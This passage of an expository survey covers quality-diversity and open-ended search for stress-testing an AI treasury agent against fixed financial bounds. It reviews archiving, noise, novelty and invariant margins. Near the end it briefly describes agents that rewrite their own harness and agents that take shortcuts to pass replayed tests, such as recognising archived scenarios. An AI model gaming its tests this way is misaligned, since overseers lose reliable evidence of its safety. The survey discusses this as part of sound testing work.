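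2. If it is closer, the newcomer may replace it, but only if the second-nearest is further away than *l*.
3. Even then, neither the objective nor the novelty may drop by more than a set percentage, and the percentage gain in one must exceed the percentage loss in the other.

Suppose a scenario at the border costs the company 10, and a new one slightly further in costs 10.5 but is 8 percent less novel. The 5 percent increase in cost doesn't make up for the 8 percent loss in novelty, so the old scenario stays.

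Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say that *l* is hard to set because its best value varies so much between tasks. Their algorithm, Dominated Novelty Search, needs neither *l* nor cells. It scores each scenario by its average distance from the few nearest scenarios that are at least as damaging, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring scenarios.

For example, suppose the archive has room for two scenarios, and each is judged by its distance from the nearest more damaging one. Scenario P causes a loss of 14, with 60 percent from bonds. Q causes a loss of 12, with 65 percent from bonds, and R causes a loss of 6, with 20 percent from bonds. P stays because no other scenario is as damaging. Q is only 5 percentage points from P, while R is 40 points away, so the archive keeps R and drops Q, even though Q's loss is twice as large.

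A basic MAP-Elites grid removes a scenario only when the search finds a more damaging one for the same cell. (The soft thresholds of CMA-MAE relax this rule.) Dominated Novelty Search can remove a scenario in any round because of new scenarios anywhere in the archive. It could therefore drop a scenario that once broke the treasury agent because the search found two more damaging ones nearby. That may be good for the search, but engineers will want the old scenario when they test the agent's next version.

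It would be safer to keep both a working archive that guides the search and a permanent store from which nothing is deleted. Cully and Demiris suggest a similar split, with one collection to drive exploration and another to return to the user. Drastic deletion can help a working archive. They also cite an experiment in which researchers regularly erased all but ten solutions from a MAP-Elites archive, which raised the number of filled cells by 20 percent in some set-ups.

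### When one lucky run holds a cell

Suppose random market moves make scenario X cost the company 8 in 95 percent of runs and 22 in the other 5 percent, while scenario Y always costs 12. Y costs more on average. But a search tries many near-copies of the same scenario, and if it runs 20 copies of X once each, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will cost 22. If one does, it takes the cell with a score of 22, and Y can't replace it.

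Flageat and Cully (2023) found in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* that MAP-Elites tends to keep testing similar solutions until one scores well by chance. Chance can also affect the measures. A scenario that lands once by chance in a hard-to-reach cell may stay there for the rest of the search because no other scenario competes for the cell.

Repeated trials correct both errors. If three more runs of X score 8 each, its average falls from 22 to 15, then 12.7, then 11.5, and Y overtakes it.

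The simplest method runs each new scenario a fixed number of times and averages the results. If a round allows 1,024 simulations and each new scenario takes 32, the search can try only 32 new scenarios per round. Flageat and Cully found that this method can also limit exploration. In their walking tasks, early solutions that worked only some of the time were probably useful stepping stones, and averaging removed them. On the hardest task, a four-legged robot, they got much better results by admitting new solutions on little evidence and re-running the whole archive every round. However, that requires more simulations per round than the archive has entries.

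*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by using a fixed quarter of each round's simulations to retest stored solutions. The algorithm takes some solutions out of the archive, reruns them, and combines the new results with all their earlier ones. It then puts each solution back in the cell that the combined results indicate. A cell has room for eight solutions. Only the best appears in the final archive, but the others can replace it, so Y would still be available when X's average fell. The algorithm matched or beat five earlier ones on every task. Adding the same mechanism to another well-known algorithm improved its results on all three tasks tried, with no extra simulations.

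Researchers measure how much of an archive is due to luck by re-running every solution hundreds of times and building a corrected archive from the results. They call the original the illusory archive. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) describes a way to improve a finished archive by altering its solutions until they behave more consistently.

A stress test should copy only part of this. Noise from a robot's sensor is a measurement error, but a loss of 22 in one run out of 20 is a real loss that takes the company's capital below zero. Flageat and colleagues use the median of 512 runs for their corrected archive. For X the median would almost certainly be 8, which hides the breach. An invariant has to hold in every run, so the record should include the result and seed of each one, and the permanent store should keep any scenario that has ever caused a breach. The average is still useful for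 deciding which scenario holds the cell.

### When scores go out of date

Suppose an update makes the treasury agent sell all its bonds once they fall 5 percent. In the original scenario, where bonds fall 10 percent, it now loses 3 on bonds instead of 6, and still loses 4 on A. Its total loss drops from 10 to 7, and the share due to bonds drops from 60 to 43 percent, so the scenario belongs in a different cell even though its settings haven't changed. Unless someone reruns it, it will stay in its old cell with a score of 10, and the search will reject a new scenario for that cell that makes the updated agent lose 9.

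If markets change and engineers re-estimate how bonds and shares move together, the severity of every stored scenario changes, and some scenarios move to another severity band.

*Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2024) addresses archives whose scores change at unknown times. To detect a change, the program re-runs a few stored solutions and compares the results with the old ones. It chooses either the solutions that have gone longest without a run or those that newcomers are about to replace. Any difference counts as a change. The program then re-runs whatever newcomers are about to replace, so that newcomers are not judged against outdated scores. If a re-run solution moves to another occupied cell, the program re-runs the occupant too, and so on.

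Gallotta and colleagues tested this on two tasks that changed every ten rounds. The first was to find 100 numbers close to a target, with both the target and the measures shifting. The second was to land a simulated spacecraft in varying wind and turbulence. The table gives the average share of stored solutions that would still have had a place in the archive if the researchers had re-run them all.

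| Task and algorithm | No re-runs | Check those facing replacement | Check the oldest | Re-run everything after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, MAP-Elites | 73% | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| Target, CMA-ME | 58% | 66% | 90% | 100% |
| Lander, MAP-Elites | 59% | 63% | 74% | 99% |
| Lander, CMA-ME | 44% | 49% | 78% | 100% |

Checking the oldest works better because a newcomer that lands in an empty cell has no occupant to compete with, and so triggers no check. Checking the oldest also takes far fewer simulations than re-running everything. On the target task with MAP-Elites, it took 315 simulations after a change to bring this share to 75 percent, compared with 1,941 for a full re-run. On the lander task it took 142 instead of 522, but it reached 75 percent after fewer than half of the changes.

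In a stress test, the stored solutions are the scenarios, and the system under test is part of what changes. Its developers usually know when they release a new version, so they don't need a program to detect it. Re-running the full 240-cell treasury archive takes at most 240 simulations, compared with the thousands needed to build it, and also tests the new version. Automatic detection is more useful for unannounced changes, such as a supplier replacing the language model behind the agent.

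Gallotta and colleagues assume that results contain no noise, but with a noisy agent, almost every re-run would look like a change. A program would have to compare each new result with the spread of earlier ones, which is another reason to store every result. They also note that old conditions can return. If the developers go back to version 14 of the agent, its old scores become correct again, so new results should be added to the record without overwriting the old ones.

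### Which scenarios last?

A scenario can enter an archive and soon lose its place. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) asked whether anything about a parent predicts which of its offspring will last. They ran Dominated Novelty Search for 10,000 rounds on a robot arm and two simulated walking robots, and checked which new entries were still in the archive 1,000 rounds later.

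Several signals were related to entry and survival in opposite ways. The clearest was lineage depth, the number of copying steps between a parent and its first ancestor. Parents with longer lineages were less likely to have offspring that entered the archive but more likely to have offspring that lasted. The link between depth and survival was stronger in larger archives, where fewer entries are replaced in each round.

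Calamita and colleagues found that choosing parents by such signals did not help. They tried favouring parents with a high objective, which also predicted survival on one of the walking tasks. When the best-ranked parent was about seven times as likely to be chosen as the worst, the QD-score matched that of a uniform choice. When it was about 22,000 times as likely, the QD-score fell by 43.6 percent in an archive of 1,024 solutions and by 64.4 percent in one of 4,096. In the larger archive, coverage fell from nearly 100 percent to 52 percent, while the best single score hardly changed. Favouring long lineages did no better than favouring short ones or choosing at random.

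Cully and Demiris had more success by raising a parent's score by 1 when its offspring enters the archive and lowering it by 0.5 when it doesn't, so that the search moves away from parents that have stopped producing anything new. Their algorithms with this rule outperformed the others they tested. Fixed preferences seem riskier because they keep sending the search back to the same few parents. None of these experiments used failure scenarios, so choosing parents uniformly is a sensible default for a stress test. The parent field is still worth keeping for tracing how a failure arose.

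### Does a new scenario add anything?

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and covers the loss if one of them fails. It uses stress scenarios to decide how large its default fund should be, and European rules require it to review those scenarios at least once a year.

In *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*, Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2021) propose two scores for comparing an old set of scenarios with a new one. For each of many test portfolios, they find the scenario in the set that causes the largest loss, then calculate the most plausible scenario that would cause the same loss. One score is the plausibility of the stored scenario divided by that of the calculated one. The other is the cosine of the angle between the two scenarios, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

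Suppose a portfolio holds only bonds, and bonds and shares follow the same bell curve as in the previous section. In the worst stored scenario, bonds fall by 8 percent and shares don't move, which is a distance of 2.5 from normal. In the most plausible scenario where bonds fall by 8 percent, shares also fall by 9.6 percent, and the distance is 2. The plausibility score is exp(−(2.5² − 2²)/2), or 0.32, and the direction score is 0.64. Adding this more plausible scenario to the set would raise both scores to 1.

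Cohort and colleagues tried this with 264 portfolios of two euro-area bonds each. The original six scenarios moved the interest rates of the safest issuers and of all issuers in the same direction, while four new scenarios moved them in opposite directions. The average plausibility score rose from 0.420 to 0.530 and the direction score from 0.766 to 0.833. For one portfolio, the new worst scenario caused 2.2 times the loss of the old one and was about 19 times as plausible. For another, the new worst scenario caused a larger loss but was less plausible, so someone would have to decide whether to keep it. Cohort and colleagues say that good scores are a reason not to reject a set of scenarios, which is weaker than a reason to accept it.

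The formulas assume a portfolio that stays the same during the crisis, so they don't fit an agent that trades. Counting how often a scenario is the worst case works for such an agent too. In the same experiment, the four new scenarios became the worst case for 60 of the 264 portfolios. Engineers could run several versions of the treasury agent, along with the simple reference agents, through every scenario and count the same way. A scenario that is never the worst case adds little, even if it has its own cell. It might still matter for a future version, so engineers could run it less often instead of deleting it.

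### Who chooses the measures?

The people who run the search usually choose the measures, picking properties they already suspect are important. A good choice can separate failures with different causes. In Nikolaidis's work on robots that share a workspace with people, one measure was the highest probability that the robot assigned to a wrong guess about the person's goal. The archive could therefore include failures in which the robot guessed correctly. In one, the objects' positions led the arm towards its joint limits, and the robot had to plan again.

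A poor choice of measures puts unrelated failures in the same cell, where the search keeps only the most damaging one. Suppose the treasury agent misreads the notice of the margin rule in one scenario and runs short of cash, but loses only 11 in capital. If that scenario shares a cell with the one that loses 14.2, the search discards it, and nobody learns that the agent misreads notices. Keeping a separate archive for each invariant, with that invariant's margin as the objective, would prevent this. So would adding a measure that records which bound the agent came closest to breaking.

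Crude measures don't always lose this much. In the maze experiment, Vassiliades and colleagues afterwards blocked some passages to create 16 new mazes, each with a single route to the goal. An archive that recorded only where the robot finished didn't distinguish between routes, but in most cases it contained, for each new maze, a program that came very close to the goal. A stress test shouldn't rely on this, because the archive had kept different routes by accident.

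The developers of a system may share the blind spots that caused its faults, so it would help if somebody else proposed some of the measures. It would also help to save every run, including those that never entered the archive. Nikolaidis warns that an archive of every sampled scenario would need far more memory, but a record like the one at the start of this section takes up about a kilobyte, so 10,000 fit in ten megabytes on disk. If somebody later thinks of a better measure, a program can calculate it for all the old runs and sort them into a new archive. For example, the settings for the joystick-controlled arm include the positions of the bottles, so a program could work out which bottles stood in line without repeating any simulations.

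## Can the generator keep finding new kinds of scenario?

A new measure can sort old runs into a new archive, but it can't add a kind of shock that none of them contained. Every treasury scenario so far consists of nine numbers describing a fall in bond prices, a bankruptcy and a margin rule. A search over those numbers can't produce a two-day payment system outage or a forged invoice from a supplier. Once it has filled every cell it can reach, it can only replace scenarios with more damaging ones of the same kind.

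In open-ended generation, the space of scenarios grows during the search. Most research on this aims to train a learning program by continually giving it new exercises. Testers, who want to evaluate a system rather than train it, can use only some of these methods.

### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, generated obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Their algorithm keeps a population of courses, each paired with an agent, which is a small neural network that controls the legs. It begins with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats four steps:

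1. Pick courses on which the paired agent already scores at least 200 (a course counts as solved at 230). Copy them with small changes, such as taller stumps or wider gaps.
2. Try the parent course's agent on each copy. Reject the copy if the agent scores below 50, which means it is too hard, or above 300, which means it is too easy. This filter is the minimal criterion. The most novel of the remaining copies have priority, and the oldest courses retire when the population is full.
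3. Train every agent a little on its own course.
4. From time to time, try every agent on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

The last step, called transfer, can help even on easy courses. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright agent back to the flat ground. After more training it scored 349, while the crouching agent reached 309 with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

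New agents trained from scratch did poorly on courses that POET had already solved. On three of these courses, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Anyone who saw only these agents might have concluded that the courses were impossible. This is another reason to keep a treasury scenario even if all the simple reference agents fail it.

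### What a tester can keep

A stress test can mutate and archive scenarios as POET does, but it needs a different minimal criterion. POET rejects a course if the agent scores below 50 on it, because the agent would learn little from it. A tester is looking for scenarios that the treasury agent handles very badly, so the limit on difficulty should depend on how well the reference agents do instead.

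Minimal criterion coevolution (Brant and Stanley, 2017) has a more suitable rule. The algorithm evolves mazes and maze-solving programs together. A maze may reproduce if at least one program solves it, and a program may reproduce if it solves at least one maze. By analogy, a treasury scenario would qualify if at least one agent got through it without breaking a bound. Wang and colleagues point out that the rule discards a maze no program can solve yet, even if one could learn to with practice. A tester could keep such scenarios on a waiting list and retry them whenever a better reference agent became available.

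The limit on how easy a scenario can be should be loose, because the archive also needs scenarios that the current treasury agent passes. It would make sense to drop a scenario only if even poor agents pass it comfortably.

Training and transfer change the agents, so they can't be used on the system being tested, which has to stay as it is. They could still be used to improve the reference agents. Transfer also involves running many agents in many scenarios, and the results are a good measure of novelty.

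### Novelty as a change in ranking

The original POET measured novelty using the same hand-picked numbers that described the courses, such as stump height and gap width. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a measure that needs no knowledge of obstacle courses. It treats two environments as different if the same group of agents ranks in a different order in each. For example, a walker that always holds one leg up comes last on flat ground because it wastes energy, but it may come first among tall stumps.

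The program runs all current and archived agents in an environment. It clips their scores to a fixed range, since differences among very low or near-perfect scores are not very informative, and then replaces the scores with ranks, scaled from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best. The environment's novelty is the average distance from its list of ranks to the five most similar lists, as in novelty search.

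The next table applies this to three invented treasury agents. The first does nothing. The second sells half its bonds on day 5 if they have fallen by at least 5 percent. The third lends nothing to other firms and keeps that €20 million in bonds instead. The entries are losses in millions of euros. With clipping, any loss above 20 would count as 20.

| Scenario | Does nothing | Sells on day 5 | Lends nothing | Scaled ranks |
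|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds −10%, A survives | 6 | 5.1 | 8 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Bonds −20%, A survives | 12 | 10.2 | 16 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Bonds −10%, A fails | 10 | 9.1 | 8 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The second scenario doubles every loss but leaves the order unchanged, so its distance from the first is zero. In the third scenario, A's failure moves the agent that lends nothing from last place to first, which puts the scenario at a distance of 1.22 from the other two. If everything collapses on the first day, all three agents lose at least 20 and tie. The first such scenario would count as fairly new, and later ones would count as copies of it.

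This measure could recognise a new kind of shock that nobody had thought to describe, but only if the agents respond to it differently. If they all misread legal notices in the same way, a misleading notice may leave the ranking unchanged. Using more agents also allows more possible rankings. Without ties, three agents can be ranked in only six orders, whereas ten can be ranked in about 3.6 million. Old versions of the treasury agent would be useful as additional agents, as long as they behave differently enough.

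Ranking needed about 82 percent more computation than the hand-designed measure to produce courses of the same variety and difficulty. But it let Wang and colleagues use a much richer description of the ground, a small neural network that outputs the height at each point and can grow new parts as it evolves.

Wang and colleagues tracked progress by counting the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agents produced so far in the run, and that some agent eventually solved. For the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, when its few types of obstacle offered little new. For the enhanced version, it was still rising at 60,000 rounds, although more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to master. The researchers expected this count to flatten eventually too, because the walker can physically cross only so many courses.

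### Scenarios written as programs

A language model can write an environment as a program, so scenarios are no longer limited to those a fixed list of numbers can describe. For the language-model shocks discussed earlier, the model only supplied figures and wording for a simulator that people had already built.

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) used this approach to invent tasks for simulated robots. Their program picks a task from the archive at random and shows a language model the most similar tasks, including ones that robots failed to learn. The model proposes a new task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then writes the code that sets up the scene, moves it forward in time, awards points and determines when the attempt is over. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and up to five tries to fix the code.

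Next, a language model compares the finished task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. This second check is necessary because the model that proposes tasks sees only a few of the old ones. Faldor and colleagues use a language model as the judge because a generator can produce endless tasks that differ only trivially, such as kicking a ball to slightly different parts of a goal, and because earlier formulas for "interesting" failed when a search optimised against them. If the task passes, a robot trains on it, and the task enters the archive whether or not the robot succeeds.

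In principle, such a generator could produce anything a computer can simulate, though Faldor and colleagues restricted it to one physics simulator in their experiments. For the treasury agent, the same method could add the two-day payment outage by having the language model rewrite the function that sends payments to reject them on those days.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both the environments and the control programs that act in them. The environments are mazes, two-dimensional navigation tasks and simulated city streets. In each round, the model writes several variants of the latest environment, and the algorithm keeps the one in which a mixture of all the control programs so far does worst. The model then writes a new control program for that environment. The mazes gained locked doors and keys, and the streets gained drivers who brake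 abruptly.

A model that generates environments to produce the worst result will make them impossible if it can. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore allowed it to use only ready-made functions that keep each environment feasible. This makes the environments more reliable but less open-ended, since the model can only combine these functions. The selection rule also rewards only difficulty, like the worst-case optimisers discussed at the beginning. Sygkounas and colleagues name stronger diversity checks as a future step.

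They also found that the newest control program could do worse than the mixture in older environments. This supports the earlier argument for keeping scenarios that a previous version passed.

### Is the new scenario sound?

A broken scenario can look like a valuable find, because the system fails it every time. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, had to deal with this when they evolved maths problems for a language model to train on. They used MAP-Elites, with a cell for each setting, such as work or the environment. The objective was

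p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model solves the problem. It is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. A problem with a wrong stored answer scores close to zero, because the model rarely gives that answer, so it seldom stays in the archive.

A tester can't use this objective in the same way. A sound scenario that the treasury agent always fails also scores zero, so the tester would discard it along with the broken scenarios.

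One of their published examples has a subtle flaw. The original problem is to find how long a fog bank takes to cross a city 72 miles wide at 9 miles every 256 minutes. In the rewritten version, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far side. The stored answer is 384 minutes, which is correct if the speed falls steadily over time. If it falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399 minutes. A model that used the second reading would get no credit for a defensible answer. A language model could write a new rule that is ambiguous in the same way, and the treasury agent would appear to break it if it followed the other reading.

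Röpke and colleagues took three precautions that would also suit written rules. Their program is less likely to choose a problem as a parent if it is many rewrites away from an original. The program regularly replaces a few archived problems with clean ones from the starting set, so that errors don't build up. It also rejects a rewrite whose wording is too close to its parent's.

The strictest checks come from work on agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, collected 47,678 environments from public sources and kept only 127 after filtering for quality, solvability and difficulty. They then added newly generated ones and had language models make the environments harder, one generation at a time. The models write down the expected sequence of situations and skills, then add a step, change a situation or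 require a rarer skill. Each new environment must pass three checks:

1. A stored reference solution succeeds.
2. An empty solution, which does nothing, fails.
3. A reviewer program finds no fault against a list of quality rules.

During development, people also reviewed the accepted environments. Whenever they found a fault that the checks had missed, Fan and colleagues added a rule for it, until the reviewers found no more.

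The reference solution proves that a task is possible even if every current agent fails it. For the treasury agent, the equivalent would be a stored sequence of trades, chosen without knowledge of future prices, that keeps capital and free cash within their bounds.

The second check catches a scoring program that passes every agent. It shouldn't be copied exactly, because doing nothing is sometimes the right response to a shock, for example when bond prices dip and recover within a week. A tester could instead run an agent designed to break the bound, such as one that spends all its cash on the first day, and confirm that the simulator reports a breach.

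Fan and colleagues made tasks harder without running the agent they meant to train. Over 15 generations, the pass rates of three strong models fell to zero when the language models editing the tasks could change several steps at once. When they could change only one step at a time, the pass rates stayed above zero, perhaps because successive edits kept changing the same step and partly undid one another. The experiment is good evidence that a generator can keep making tasks harder, but weaker evidence that it can find new kinds of task, because a longer sequence of steps may repeat the same difficulties.

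### Does the novelty last?

An archive can grow for a long time without becoming much more varied. In *QD-Rec*, Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026) searched for recommendations, each consisting of an item and a written reason for choosing it. One task was to suggest companies for Disney to buy. A language model compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and admitted it if it seemed new. If it didn't, the candidate could only replace its nearest neighbour, and only by beating it.

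The archives kept growing throughout each search's 1,000 evaluations, but their semantic diversity, the average difference in meaning between two entries, changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues think this is probably because later entries differed from their neighbours but lay within the region the archive already spanned. A treasury archive could similarly fill with hundreds of slightly different margin rules, each of which a language model had judged new.

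However, a few new entries hardly affect average diversity, even if they are very different from the rest. Suppose an archive has 190 entries with an average difference of 0.35, close to the final figure for Disney. If ten entries of a new kind are added, each twice as far from the old ones as those are from each other, the average rises only to about 0.38. A tester would care a great deal about those ten, so it would be better to track how far each new entry is from all the existing ones, or whether it changes the ranking of the agents.

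Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tested whether simulated evolution continues without an objective. Artificial organisms survive if they stay within limits on energy and resources. In 7 of 12 runs, evolution remained active, meaning enough genetic changes persisted for more than 500 generations. But the organisms' complexity, measured by how hard their descriptions are to compress, levelled off in all seven. Letting organisms alter their surroundings didn't help. Sharma defines open-ended growth more strictly, as a continuing rise in complexity, and reports that no experiment on the platform has achieved it.

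This result comes from a single small platform, and variety matters more than complexity in a stress test. Still, it is consistent with the experience with POET that a system can keep generating output after it has stopped producing anything fundamentally new.

Using several different language models may help the generator keep finding new kinds of scenario. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. They compared one language model working alone, four copies of the same model, and a team of four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each arrangement had about 250 model calls per round. The models in each team worked in parallel and shared their best programs after each round.

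| Arrangement | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

The teams of copies covered slightly fewer cells than a single model, so the mixed team's wider coverage can't have come from parallel work alone. In the mixed team, 42 to 48 percent of shared programs landed in a cell that was empty for the recipient, compared with 9 to 35 percent in teams of copies. The QD-scores are less certain, because a chart caption in the same paper gives the highest score to the teams of copies.

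Using a mix of models to write shocks also seems sensible, because a single model tended to write very similar recessions. But Donaghy and Rastogi tested only one game and measured coverage on a fixed grid. In their test, a mixed team filled a known space better. Whether it would also keep finding shocks outside that space is untested.

### Should anyone want an unpredictable tester?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended systems are inherently hard to oversee. They adopt a definition that requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable. The products are novel if an observer who stops learning will always meet a later one that is harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who has seen more of them predicts the next ones better. If a system's products are novel in this sense, nobody can list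 its future products in advance and check that they are safe.

Sheth and colleagues add that such a system's results are hard to reproduce because small early differences grow. They also describe a trade-off in which a system can't have speed, novelty and safety all at once.

Unpredictability is partly an advantage for a tester, because it addresses Barr's worry about predictable stress tests. Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend using open-ended systems to attack other AI systems and expose their weaknesses, and to anticipate harmful developments. They also report the opposing views that current open-ended systems are too weak to do much harm and that too much caution would hold back progress.

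Such a system is easier to justify for testing than for most other purposes, because it produces scenarios in a simulator, and people can inspect them before they affect anything else. This depends on keeping the generated code away from real accounts and networks. The archive also needs protection, since a thief could use a collection of ways to break the treasury agent.

Individual scenarios are easier to reproduce than the search that found them. It may be impossible to repeat the chance steps that led the search to a payment outage, but anyone can rerun that scenario if the archive includes its generated code.

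Human attention is the harder limit. Sheth and colleagues suggest a complexity budget, which restricts how complicated new products may be so that people can still understand them. For the treasury archive, each new scenario might add at most one mechanism, such as the payment outage, to its parent, so that a reviewer has only one unfamiliar thing to check. This would slow the search, but speed is the easiest of the three to give up when the alternative is many failures that nobody can interpret.

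## How is a changing system checked against fixed bounds?

However strange the generated scenarios become, every version of the treasury agent has to stay within the same bounds. A program can check this only if people write each bound as an inequality between numbers that the simulator records. Suppose the company's risk committee wants the agent to stay solvent, keep enough cash to hand and not depend too heavily on one borrower. In millions of euros, its invariants are:

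- capital is at least 8;
- free cash is at least 8;
- no claim on another firm is above 10.

These replace the two bounds in the earlier archive record. No company could meet them in a total collapse, so the committee also has to decide how severe a shock they cover. Here they cover market moves up to a distance of 3 from normal, a failure of A in which creditors recover half their money, and a deposit of up to 5. Version 1, the agent used so far, does nothing during a crisis and passes. In the worst market move within that range, bonds fall by 12 percent and 8.8 of capital remains. The archive can keep harsher scenarios for information without counting them against the agent.

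The limit on claims is easier to enforce than the other two bounds. The agent decides how much it lends, so a few lines of code can refuse any loan above 10. Capital and free cash also depend on markets, borrowers and regulators, so the developers need stress tests to find out whether those bounds hold.

### From a bound to a margin

The margin is the value minus the bound for a minimum, and the bound minus the value for a maximum. In the original scenario, bonds fall by 10 percent, A fails and a new rule ties up 5 in cash. Version 1 ends with 10 in capital (a margin of 2) and 15 in free cash (a margin of 7). Its largest claim, the 8 that A owed at the start, also has a margin of 2.

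A margin of 2 may be comfortable for one bound and tight for another, so the committee divides each margin by a scale. It could choose the scales so that a scaled margin of −1 is equally bad for every bound. For capital and cash, −1 should mean that nothing is left, which makes the scale 8. For claims, the committee might decide that lending 4 too much is just as bad, which makes the scale 4. The scaled margins are then 0.25 for capital, 0.875 for cash and 0.5 for claims.

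The result for a whole run is the smallest scaled margin over all invariants i and all days t:

M = minᵢ minₜ mᵢ(t).

Engineers who test vehicles and control systems call this number robustness. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) gives the general result that a positive value guarantees the condition holds and a negative value guarantees it fails. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) sets out the rules for combining conditions. If all of them must hold, the combined robustness is the minimum of their values. If one condition must hold at all times, its robustness is the minimum over time. If any one of several conditions is enough, the combined robustness is the maximum. For example, if the committee accepted either 8 in cash or an unused credit line of 8, the robustness would be the larger of those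 two margins.

The developers propose version 2, which moves 10 from cash to bonds to earn more interest. The table gives the value and scaled margin for each bound.

| Version and conditions | Capital | Free cash | Largest claim | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, calm | 20 (1.5) | 20 (1.5) | 8 (0.5) | 0.5 |
| 1, archived scenario | 10 (0.25) | 15 (0.875) | 8 (0.5) | 0.25 |
| 2, calm | 20 (1.5) | 10 (0.25) | 8 (0.5) | 0.25 |
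| 2, archived scenario | 9 (0.125) | 5 (−0.375) | 8 (0.5) | −0.375 |

Version 2 passes every bound in calm conditions, but in the archived scenario the deposit leaves it with only 5 in free cash. Checking every day matters because if the simulation continued and A's administrators paid out the remaining 4 on day 30, free cash would rise to 9, and a check on the final day alone would miss the breach.

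The choice of scale can change which bound seems closest to being broken. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) warns that a run with a smaller scaled margin may be further from failure in absolute terms. If the committee had divided the claims margin by the limit of 10, the result would have been 0.2 for version 1, below the 0.25 for capital. A's debt was 8 before any shock, so the smallest margin would have been exactly 0.2 in every scenario that left capital and cash above 9.6, and a search could not have used it to rank those scenarios.

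### Why not count violations?

If A fails and bonds fall by 8, 10 or 12 percent, version 1's margin is 0.4, 0.25 or 0.1 respectively. No bound is broken in any of these cases, so a search that counts violations scores all three the same, even though larger falls bring the company closer to failure. A search that minimises the margin can follow the trend. Counting also works poorly after a bound breaks, because it treats a shortfall of one euro the same as a shortfall of five million.

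Margins also reveal gradual erosion. Ten updates might each reduce the smallest margin by 0.02 without violating a bound, but together they would remove 0.20 of version 1's original 0.25. The gate should therefore compare each proposal with the first approved version as well as the latest one.

*ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025), a report on an annual competition for tools that search for failures in control systems, explains that these tools typically measure how close an input comes to breaking a requirement and stop once they find one that does. A quality-diversity search would continue, looking for the smallest such margin in every cell. Because the search maximises its objective, the designers would use a constant minus the margin, with the constant large enough to keep the result positive. Otherwise, adding a scenario that the agent passes could lower the QD-score, which counts an empty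 cell as zero.

The margin is less helpful where it jumps. Once bonds have fallen by about 14.3 percent, B goes bankrupt and the company suddenly loses another 1.2. Earlier values of the margin don't predict this loss. *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* notes that most search techniques are often ineffective when the quantity they minimise is discontinuous. The archive helps because it keeps scenarios from many regions, and one of them may already lie beyond the jump.

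### The whole loop

A full check of a proposed change would have five steps:

1. The developers, or the agent itself, propose a change. The developers freeze a copy of the changed agent so that it can't learn during the test.
2. A program replays the archive on the copy and records the new margins, since the old ones describe an earlier version.
3. A fresh search looks for the smallest margins of the new version, starting from a mixture of archived and random scenarios.
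4. The gate rejects the change if any margin within the agreed range of severity is negative.
5. The program stores the new failures, even after a rejection, because a later proposal may have the same fault.

Nobody appears to have run this whole loop with a quality-diversity search, but researchers have tried several of its steps separately. *SEAGym* (2026) shows why the replay should follow every change. It let an agent rewrite its harness, the instructions and code that surround a language model, and reran the same 80 tasks at several points. The agent solved 34 tasks at the beginning and 43 at the end, but only 6 after the fourth round of changes, because a fault in the code that assembled its messages had disabled most runs. The final round happened to repair the fault, so comparing only the first and last results would have missed it. A treasury agent with real money could bankrupt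 the company while such a fault lasted.

### Why replay alone is not enough

Suppose the developers repair version 2 by adding a rule to sell bonds worth 5 on the day a regulator announces a deposit, and call the result version 3. In the archived scenario, the announcement comes on day 0 and the deposit is due on day 15. Version 3 raises its cash to 15, pays the deposit and has 10 left. Its capital ends at 9.5, so its smallest margin is 0.1875 and it passes the replay.

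A new search would soon test a shorter notice period. If the announcement comes on day 14 and the money from a bond sale takes two days to arrive, version 3 has to pay the deposit out of its original 10. Free cash falls to 5 on day 15, the same breach as before, and recovers the next day.

The old archive might contain such a scenario, but only by chance. Version 1 held so much cash that the notice period did not affect its margins, so a search against version 1 would not have selected for short notice.

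Replay also loses value when developers or agents learn from it. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) found that agents can fix failures they have seen without learning to avoid similar ones. Its agents started with an empty memory and updated it only after failed runs. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) therefore uses a separate agent to check for shortcuts before its performance test. This agent looks for task answers that have leaked into the harness and for an excessive number of worked examples. A treasury agent would be taking a similar shortcut if it sold bonds only when it recognised the archived price path.

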